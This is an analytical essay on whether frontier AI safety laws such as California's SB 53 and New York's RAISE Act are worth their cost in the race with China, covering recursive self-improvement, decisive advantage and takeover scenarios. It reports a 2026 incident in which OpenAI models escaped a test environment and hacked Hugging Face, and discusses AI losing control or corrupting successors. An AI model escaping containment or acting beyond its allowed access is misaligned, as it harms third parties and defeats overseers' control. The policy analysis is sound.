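# Weighing safety rules against speed in frontier AI, and when it matters how important AI is believed to be

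## The argument and the rules it is applied to

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2025 California and New York both enacted safety rules for these companies. A safety rule is a binding requirement on frontier developers meant to lower the chance of catastrophe. The term excludes rules about bias, copyright or privacy. A catastrophe is an irreversible disaster caused by AI, such as mass death or the permanent loss of human control.

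Many opponents of safety rules argue from competition. A rule that delays a developer shortens its lead, the number of months it is ahead of its nearest rival. A shorter lead matters more if AI is more important. The American writer Scott Alexander, who favours safety rules, set out the argument in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He grants that regulation often slows progress, and that the more important someone expects AI to be, the more they should care that the free world builds it first. By this reasoning, people who expect superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task) should worry about the race most, because they think AI "maximally important".

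The argument is strongest when it includes a reason why a few months could matter so much. If AI turns out to be transformative, changing the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a country that had it a year early would gain a good deal, but others could still catch up, as they caught up with British industry. With recursive self-improvement, however, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress compounds. A developer that reached this stage a few months before its rival might see its lead widen every month until it had a decisive advantage, meaning that it could prevent rivals from ever catching up. Alexander writes that China may well build more robots and drones than America, but that these would look much less impressive if American models had passed the threshold of superintelligence and Chinese models had not. If so, a short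 delay could permanently decide which government or company holds power, and people who believe in superintelligence have more reason than sceptics to refuse it. Many advocates of safety rules do believe in it, so they already accept the premise on which the argument depends.

### Importance on both sides

The same premise raises the stakes of an accident, so AI's importance affects both sides of the weighing: the value of winning the race and the damage an accident could do. An AI system powerful enough to give its owner lasting dominance could also do lasting harm if its owner lost control of it, and that harm would fall on the winner of the race along with everyone else.

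Suppose, to use invented figures, that a rule raises the chance that the rival wins by 2 percentage points and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 point. If the loss is 10 units from a rival's victory and 40 from a catastrophe, the rule adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units of expected loss and removes 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, so it is worth having. If someone then comes to believe that AI matters a hundred times more, and scales up both losses accordingly, the rule adds 20 units and removes 40, so it is still worth having.

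Let *p* be the added chance that the rival wins, *V* the loss if it does, *r* the reduction in the chance of catastrophe and *D* the damage a catastrophe does. Ignoring other drawbacks, the rule passes when *r* × *D* is greater than *p* × *V*. Multiplying *V* and *D* by the same number doesn't change whether the rule passes, because the number cancels. This doesn't favor rules in general. If a catastrophe does 15 units of damage instead of 40, the rule prevents an expected loss of 0.15 units but adds one of 0.2, so it fails at every level of importance.

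A belief in AI's importance can still change the answer, but only if it affects some terms more than others. It might raise *V* by more than *D*, for instance because a short lead now looks decisive. It might raise *r*, because a more powerful system is harder to control and a rule has more danger to remove. Some costs are also fixed. A company's bill for lawyers and testers is the same whether AI proves to be a useful office tool or the last invention people ever make, so the more important AI is believed to be, the smaller that bill looks relative to the stakes. Anyone who cites AI's importance for or against a rule needs to say which of these terms it changes.

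### Three rules of rising severity

Alexander sets out the argument but disputes its practical force. He estimates that the rules legislators had proposed would cost about 1 percent of what it costs to train a model, and concludes that their effect on the race with China is too small to matter and might even favour America. But he allows that rules may one day be strong enough to slow American AI substantially, and that competition with China would then be a relevant objection. His answer covers only light rules, which is a reason to test the argument on heavier ones too.

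**Rule A requires disclosure and testing for dangerous capabilities.** The examples used here are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

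*California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties fall only on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. When a company releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.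 It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025).

California regulates testing indirectly. Each company writes its own procedure, and the state can penalise the company for breaking it. The law does not prescribe any particular test or set a level of danger at which a company must stop. It also does not require a company to wait before releasing a new model, since the company may publish its report on the model on the day of release.

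The statute also sets a lower bar for "catastrophic" than the argument about superintelligence does. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. A society could recover from such an event, terrible as it would be. A rule that prevents many disasters of this size may or may not do much to prevent irreversible ones.

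New York's law closely follows California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025 and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's official text, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same thresholds as California's law and nearly the same framework duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts and, unlike a safety licence, involves no judgment about whether a model is safe.

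As of December 2026, SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York has opened its registration portal, and the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, also starts in 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York has also launched a state-run testing centre, but it can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

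In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the attack, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, probably because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and to their alteration or theft. Otherwise, an incident must involve either harm on the catastrophic scale or deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk.

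Disclosure is meant to produce evidence for the next law as well as to prevent incidents directly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which legislators may entrench bad policy by acting early or leave the public exposed by waiting. Much of Rule A's value may therefore depend on what governments later do with the information.

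**Rule B is a six-month hold before a new model's public release.** Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains one. The hold begins when the developer has a finished model, and until it ends only the developer and outside testers may use the model. The developer loses half a year of sales from that model. It can still use the model for research and other internal work, and can go on training the next one, so its progress need not be delayed by six months. Because internal use continues, the hold offers little protection against accidents before release, and the attack on Hugging Face began in testing.

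**Rule C is a limit on computing power or on automated AI research.** Such a limit is called pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow rather than delaying the release of finished models. One version would take a threshold like California's 10^26 operations, which now only triggers paperwork, and make it a ceiling for all training runs, set well above the size of current models. The other would target recursive self-improvement directly by restricting how far a company may let AI systems design their successors.

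California is considering the second version. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations that would give the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would also set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are still proposals, and adopting them would not itself impose a cap. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a much less restrictive bill in Congress, which would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement and so would be a form of Rule A.

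Rule C also takes different forms depending on whom it binds. Alexander observes that most people who want to pause AI want a mutual pause, and that the campaign group Pause AI asks for an international treaty that China would sign. The argument from competition is strongest against a limit that one country adopts alone. If a limit binds both sides and each can check that the other complies, the leading country need not lose its lead.

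### Six quantities

Judging any of these rules takes six estimates.

- The value of being first is how much worse the outcome is if the rival, rather than the preferred developer, gets there first and no catastrophe occurs.
- The time cost of the rule is the number of months by which it slows the progress of the developers it binds.
- The chance of being overtaken is the probability that this delay turns a rival from second into first, which depends on the lead and on drafting, a follower's gains from staying close behind a leader through copying, published methods, cheaper data or theft.
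- The risk removed is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, counting catastrophes that a rival might cause as well as those the bound developers might.
- The cost of waiting is the benefits lost because AI arrives later, even if nobody overtakes.
- The response of rivals is whether they speed up, slow down or carry on as before once the rule is in place.

### Who does the weighing

The value of being first depends on who "the rival" is, and legislators, governments and companies have different rivals in mind. The US government's rival is usually China, while OpenAI's is just as much Anthropic or Google. If a rule delays OpenAI by three months and Anthropic takes the lead, OpenAI's shareholders may lose a fortune while the United States loses little or nothing. A company also keeps much of the profit from being first but would bear only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe,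 so it has reason to accept more risk than the public would. Fines do little to reduce that incentive. In New York, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to it.

State legislators answer to voters who would suffer from an accident, but they do not control chip exports or foreign policy, the main tools for protecting a national lead. Members of Congress have to consider both accidents and the national lead, and AI now matters at elections. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterms, in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Democrats won both chambers, so a different majority will weigh safety against speed from January. The Trump administration has pushed for a single federal law in place of differing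 state ones.

Companies' stated reasons call for some caution. Alexander accuses industry leaders of invoking the race with China when it helps them avoid regulation and then selling China their best technology. His main evidence concerns Nvidia, which sells chips, so the charge fits Nvidia better than the developers that SB 53 binds. But developers also change their positions. OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attack may have changed the company's view of the risk, but it may equally have changed its view of what the public would tolerate, or of the advantage in having competitors under the same obligations.

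## When it matters who builds AI first

People who call AI supremely important may mean any of four claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

- Size: AI will have very large effects on the economy, science and military power.
- Speed: these effects will arrive within months or a few years instead of decades.
- Durability: whoever is ahead when they arrive will stay ahead.
- Control: the builder will be able to make the system do what the builder wants.

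Large effects make AI worth having, but they aren't enough to make it worth having first. Refrigeration changed what most of the world eats, and few people know which country had it first. A given lead matters more when AI improves faster. If the capability of the best systems doubles every year, a developer six months behind has systems about 70 percent as capable as the leader's. If it doubles every month, that developer's systems are only one sixty-fourth as capable. Even then, a lead that soon disappears is worth little unless the leader uses it to do something irreversible. There is a winner only if the leading developer keeps control of what it has built. The value of being first counts only in those cases, because it compares outcomes in which no catastrophe occurs.

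The exceptions to the cancelling described in the previous section are claims about how durable a lead is and whether the winner can control the AI. Let *q* be the chance that a victory is permanent. *V*, the expected loss if the rival wins, is then *q* times the loss from a permanent victory plus (1 − *q*) times the loss from a temporary one. Suppose the loss is 100 units for a permanent victory and 1 unit for a temporary one. *V* is about 2 units if *q* is 1 percent and about 11 if *q* is 10 percent. Raising *q* from 1 to 10 percent therefore makes being first more than five times as valuable, without changing the damage from a catastrophe. Doubts about control make being first less valuable. If the winner has an even chance of losing control, *V* halves, because in half of the cases it makes no difference who won.

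### What being first was worth in the past

In an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander tests the idea of a race on past inventions. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, and Karl Benz and Henry Ford from cars, but all developed countries now have both. Detroit and Mannheim still make cars, but so do Toyota and Tesla, which started later. Computers made several Americans very rich, but chip manufacturing is now centred in Taiwan. His one exception is the brief period when British codebreaking machines could read the German Enigma cipher, which mattered because there was a war on. He concludes that such a technology might tip the balance of a badly timed war, but otherwise a country that is behind can steal it and catch up.

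Alexander also writes that the balance of power did not change, which is true only over a few years. Over several decades, industrial technology helped the United States overtake Britain. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding concludes that wide adoption of technology explains such shifts better than invention does. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and standardised manufacturing through many American industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to become the leading economy. In Ding's account, it did not, largely because computers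 spread more widely through American business.

Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, and the countries he compares differed in many ways besides how they adopted technology. If AI follows the same pattern, a country gains most from having hospitals, factories and armed forces that use AI well, and the gain builds up over decades. A delay of a few months at the frontier would make little difference. A law that kept AI out of hospitals for years might do far more harm, even if it placed no duties on frontier developers. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander's later post, raises this worry and gives Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example. That law is not a safety rule in the sense used here, but the example shows that "AI regulation" can set a country back for reasons unrelated to who builds the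 best model.

Nuclear weapons are the best historical case for hurrying. Alexander calls them a binary technology because a country either has them or doesn't, whereas it can have a slightly worse stealth bomber. The United States gained a monopoly in 1945, which helped end a war that Japan was already losing. The monopoly lasted only until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, partly because spies had passed secrets to Moscow. American governments did not use those years to stop the Soviet programme by force, because their arsenal was small and they would have had to threaten or fight a country that had just been an ally. Even a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world would have become permanent only if its holder had made great sacrifices to keep it.

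### Normal technology or decisive advantage

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the comparison with electricity to AI as a whole. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, so they accept that AI's effects will be large, but they reject the claim that those effects will come quickly. Someone has to turn a new AI method into a useful product, and then people and organisations have to rearrange their work around it, which they argue takes decades however fast the laboratories move. Hospitals, for instance, are slow to hand decisions to software whose errors can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. In their view, a lead of months at the frontier gives a country little advantage.

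Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the opposite conclusion in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought that AI systems might be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and that huge numbers of copies could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The resulting superintelligence would give its owner "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this passage as the central assumption of the case for racing. Aschenbrenner added that a comfortable lead would help with safety, because a leader with time to spare can slow down at the most dangerous stage. This is a real benefit, but only if the leader is willing to slow down when that stage arrives.

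The idea of a decisive advantage owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological and other superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. This report uses the term more broadly, since a country might keep others from ever catching up without ruling them. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) suggests that such an advantage could have a benefit, because one actor with overwhelming power could stabilise the world if someone invented a cheap and easily built device capable of destroying humanity. Even a person with no preference between countries therefore has a reason to want some actor to win. But that reason depends on the winner being competent and well-meaning, and developers who cut safety work in order to win would undermine it.

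Katzke and Futerman find two conditions for the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. One is that its military capability must rise suddenly. If it rises gradually, rivals can build their own systems and keep rough parity, as states did when they adopted electricity, a comparison that relies on work by Ding and Allan Dafoe. Rivals who saw a slow rise towards dominance could also interfere long before it was complete.

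The other condition is that the system must defeat nuclear deterrence. The leader would have to be confident that no enemy could retaliate, even with a few surviving missiles. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe analysts' suggestions that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence without gaps. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Neither view can be tested today. A large lead in AI therefore may not bring the ability to impose one's will on a nuclear power, though the argument for racing often assumes that it does.

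### How months could become a decisive advantage

The usual reason for expecting a jump is recursive self-improvement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the strongest form of this argument, which it calls the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once the pace of research depends only on how good the best AI systems are at research, the leader's lead can only grow, and even a small one becomes insurmountable.

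In Bostrom's model, as summarised in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. As the system gets more intelligent, it contributes more of the effort itself, so if the difficulty stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. *Don't Fear the Reaper* objects that the difficulty may rise too. If effort and difficulty both rise linearly with intelligence, growth settles to a constant rate and there is no explosion.

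*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines the limits in more detail. Many models make capability *A* grow at a rate of *kA^r*, where *k* and *r* are constants. If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, and shortly before that date a lead of a single day would be an enormous gap. Ord shows that such growth is harder to get than the formula suggests. Capability can reach infinity only if the generation time, which is the time between one AI system and the better system it helps to build, shrinks rapidly towards zero. An AI system might redesign its surrounding software in seconds, but designing a better main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. Ord thinks it very unlikely that these times can shrink without limit. He finds it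 more plausible that growth would accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into a very fast exponential, and then level off at some ceiling.

Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. His description of how self-improvement ends also implies that the gap could close. The leader is far ahead during the steep part of the curve, but a follower on the same curve accelerates in the same way a few months later and can draw level once the leader reaches the ceiling. The dominance doctrine's claim that a gap can only grow therefore holds for the steep part of the curve and may fail after it. A lasting gap would require the two developers to have different ceilings, a possibility Ord leaves open. He says the type of hardware, the type of algorithm and the available training data, among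 other things, might set a ceiling, and developers could differ in all of these.

A developer that starts later might even overtake the leader. A reader who commented on Strange Loop Canon's essay pointed out that a leader a million times more capable than its rival is still only a few months ahead. If developers' systems improve at different rates, the fastest-improving one eventually wins, regardless of who started first. Suppose the leader starts six months early, but the follower improves one and a half times as fast. The follower catches up after 12 months of self-improvement, 18 months after the leader started. However, if the leader's capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable as the follower when the follower starts.

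This objection is weaker than it first appears. A later starter isn't necessarily faster, and a leader with more capable AI researchers has a better chance of finding the faster method. The leader may also prevent the follower from continuing. The commenter conceded that a leader might get rich and buy up all the chips, but doubted that any company would be ruthless enough to hold its rivals back by other means, though a government might be. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Whether a lead lasts therefore depends largely on whether the leader could disable its rivals' AI programmes in the months when it is far ahead, and whether it would choose to.

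Rivals can act before those months begin. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for a country that races. If foreign spies can steal its models and research, as they stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, its rivals keep pace. If they can't, a rival that expects to lose its independence may attack data centres and chip factories while it still can. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think the danger would rise sharply if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, which is also when a lead would be most valuable.

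### Evidence from 2026 on the feedback loop

AI systems already help to build their successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to determine whether this feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. It examines the conditions for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. Most of its authors are university economists, and the lead author works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

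Their condition multiplies three quantities: how strongly progress in algorithms responds to research effort, how much a more capable AI system adds to research effort, and how much algorithmic improvements raise the capability of the next system. If the product is greater than 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates. If it is less than 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and the process gradually stops unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

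Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. They estimate the response of algorithms to research effort at about 1 and the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

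They estimate the actual gain at roughly 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the Claude model of February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about what 9 percent a point compounds to over 16 points. To meet the threshold at every point, the total gain would have had to be more than ninefold.

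The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the return is only about 4 percent a point, far below the threshold. But the threshold of 15 percent assumes that algorithms get three times more efficient each year, and Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 percent. An actual gain of 9 percent would then be enough, and the acceleration would already have begun. However, research effort has probably grown faster lately than the calculation assumes, and correcting for that would raise the threshold again.

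The growth in AI's contribution to AI research is clearer than its current size. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic compared Claude with its human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. Both companies benefit from seeming to be close to a breakthrough, but other evidence shows the same trend. Cunningham and colleagues say their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

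Their strongest reasons for doubt are that progress also requires chips and data, which AI researchers can't supply by thinking harder. Testing new algorithms takes chips. Some improvements in algorithms help only in very large training runs, so better ideas might soon stop helping a developer that stopped adding computing power. A shortage of good training data could have the same effect. If chips turn out to be the limit, having the most chips will help a country more than having a model that is a few months newer.

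The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could improve very fast at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly elsewhere. This might still give a state a large advantage in hacking. It would be less likely to give the state the working missile defences and submarine detection it would need to attack a nuclear power, because those depend on physical experiments and factories.

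Forecasts vary, partly because they are about different events. In August 2025 the median expert in a METR study saw a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster an 8 percent chance, that by 2029 effective computing power (a measure that counts both chips and better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. This could happen without an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues stress that fully automating research doesn't guarantee acceleration if new ideas also become harder to find. A self-sustaining loop is a serious possibility, but nobody has yet shown that one exists, so this evidence doesn't justify setting *q* close to zero or one.

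### What difference the winner makes

If a lead becomes decisive and the winner keeps control, the value of being first depends on how much worse the rival's rule would be.

Some people fear a dictatorship winning the race to build AI because its rule might never end. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often refuse to go beyond a certain point. A regime whose police, soldiers and officials were machines would not have this limit. Its subjects could not overthrow it, and its generals would have no army to turn against it. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. If this is right, the loss would include the freedom of everyone who lived afterwards, and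 could approach the scale of a catastrophe.

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery collects statements like these and finds that they shift between three fears: that China might conquer or control Western countries, that it might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, or that it might merely make its own government impossible to overthrow. Conquest would justify placing a very high value on being first. If other countries copied China's system, that would be a serious loss for democracy, but they could later change their minds. A regime that secured itself at home would be terrible for many of its own citizens, but an American who counts that harm as a result of losing the race implicitly assumes that an American victory would have brought the regime down.

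Panickssery considers conquest by China unlikely. China has one overseas military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700. It spends 1.7 percent of its national income on its armed forces, compared with America's 3.4 percent. It has almost no record of organising coups abroad, and it promises never to use nuclear weapons first, although Katzke and Futerman note that its recent nuclear build-up casts some doubt on this. Panickssery also gives the best counterargument. A European in 1895 might have dismissed American industrial growth because the United States had a tiny army and kept to its own continent, and would soon have been proved wrong. Past restraint is weak evidence about a country that has never had the chance to dominate others easily. But if unlimited power would corrupt any government, it would corrupt an American one too, and it would matter less which country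 won.

Some people who take superintelligence seriously think it would matter little who builds it first, because abundance would lower the stakes. Alexander argues that China put Uighurs in camps because it feared revolt, and that a ruler with superintelligence would have no revolt to fear. There would also be enough wealth for the ruler to give everyone a wonderful life at almost no cost. On this view, the ruler needs only enough decency not to be a sadist, and Alexander thinks Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet that standard. He concludes that replacing one of them with another isn't worth much extra risk to human survival.

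The argument is stronger against fears about poverty than against fears about freedom. A ruler may persecute people because he disapproves of how they live or what they believe, and wealth does not remove that motive. Alexander himself lists questions that would remain after a technological transformation, such as when people may have children and which simulated worlds they may consent to enter. He is content to leave these to China's National People's Congress, the American constitution or Meta's corporate charter. Yet if the winner's answers are permanent, they could affect more people than any political decision in history. Abundance is a reason to reduce *V*, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

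Another reply is that winning the race could endanger democracy in the winner's own country. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system strong enough to overpower foreign militaries would also be strong enough to overpower domestic opponents. In practice a small group would control it: one company, one project leader or one part of the security services. That group could stage a coup, so democracy would survive only through its goodwill. Racing makes this worse, because courts, legislators and voters have little chance to oversee a project that must be fast and secret.

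William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people could use AI to seize permanent control of a country or an AI company before AI systems were capable of seizing it for themselves, because taking power is easier with the help of humans who already have some. Nobody could count on a later, wiser superintelligence to restore the balance, since the people who had seized power would control it.

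This reply directly affects *V*. If there is a 30 percent chance that an American victory also ends in dictatorship, and the two dictatorships would be equally bad, an American victory avoids only 70 percent of the loss that people usually attribute to a Chinese one. The 30 percent figure is invented, but any honest estimate of *V* needs one like it. The reply also points to a possible second benefit of safety rules, since requiring companies to report what they do with their unreleased models could make a secret seizure of power harder as well as an accident less likely.

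Finally, the race may have no winner. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that pursuing a decisive advantage may be flawed from the start because advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that it is more likely if the assumptions behind racing are true. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too suddenly for rival militaries or rival AI systems to respond, which would leave the builder very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Methods that worked on one system may fail on a successor many times more capable. Alexander gives the example of a person who goes to sleep with a slightly superhuman AI and wakes up with a godlike one, with no chance to correct it in between.

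*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that AI systems could also speed up safety research, which could restore some of the lost time. This would help only if people could trust the systems doing the research, since an untrustworthy system might corrupt its successors. Speed therefore tends to make being first more valuable and control less likely. A person who becomes more confident in a sudden explosion should usually give more weight to both the value of being first and the risk of losing control, though there is no reason the two should increase by the same amount.

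Whether a government builds superintelligence can depend on how bad it thinks a rival's dominance would be compared with human extinction. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government on the brink of building superintelligence. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will go ahead, accepting a 10 percent risk to avoid a 20 percent one. But if China would certainly keep control of its own system, and Chinese dominance is less than half as bad as extinction, going ahead is a mistake. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, took the extreme view that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run a risk of ending humanity.

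### The charge of having it both ways

Alexander argues that many opponents of delay hold two incompatible views. They say that nobody needs to worry about controlling AI because it is just another technology, but also that there is no time to worry about it because winning the race is vital. He replies that if AI is like electricity, there is no race worth winning, and if there is such a race, controlling AI is the most urgent problem in the world.

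He names nobody who both calls AI ordinary and considers the race to build it vital, and some prominent people on each side don't hold both views. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as an ordinary technology, and nothing in their account makes being first decisive. Donald Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", clearly thinks the race is vital and has not called AI ordinary. His position is open to a different criticism. If AI settles everything for whoever has it, he needs to explain better how its owner will keep control of it.

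Some positions between the two that Alexander describes are also consistent. AI could be like the stealth bomber, an advantage that matters greatly if war breaks out while only one side has it. Someone who expects a war over Taiwan could reasonably value a one-year lead without believing in superintelligence. The lead's value would be limited, since it depends on the chance of war during that year and on how much AI would affect the result. Or AI could shift power slowly through adoption, as Ding's examples suggest. Strange Loop Canon describes the penalty for losing in a world of "mundane AI" as becoming like Europe, which is "not that bad", while in a world where AI is like a god, "losing is forever". A country may well want to avoid becoming like Europe, but a slow contest over adoption gives it no reason to treat every month at the frontier as critical.

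The best defence against the charge is uncertainty about how important AI will be. A legislator might think that AI is 95 percent likely to be an ordinary technology and 5 percent likely to give someone a decisive advantage. She could sensibly worry about the race because of that 5 percent, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. But the 5 percent also contains most of the danger of losing control. If she counts it when estimating the harm a delay could do, but assumes AI is ordinary when estimating how much risk a safety rule could remove, she makes the error that Alexander describes.

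Strange Loop Canon directs the accusation back at Alexander, arguing that his defence of safety rules treats self-improvement as important enough to worry about but not important enough for speed to matter. Someone who fears an intelligence explosion does have to accept that months could be valuable at that stage. Alexander can consistently favour the rules he defends only if they cause very little delay or remove enough risk to justify it.

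## Estimating how much time a rule costs

Estimates of a safety rule's burden are usually in dollars, but a lead is measured in months, so anyone weighing a rule has to convert one into the other. Alexander's estimate for Rule A, in Astral Codex Ten, is a useful place to start because he shows his arithmetic. He estimates the cost of testing whether a model can hack infrastructure or help someone make biological weapons. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, and he puts their yearly budgets at about $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work, because big companies pay higher salaries. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost of training.

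People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent of the training cost. He adds perhaps another 1 percent for rules on independent audits and chip-tracking technology, which he expects safety advocates to seek next.

These percentages apply only to the largest training runs. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) notes that a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, cost roughly $100 million when policy researchers proposed that threshold in 2023. A company that spent $25 million testing such a model would add 25 percent to its training cost, though it could choose to spend less because SB 53 doesn't prescribe the tests. A company of that size is also unlikely to be the one keeping the United States ahead of China, so a heavy burden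 on it would harm domestic competition more than the country's lead.

### Converting computing power into time

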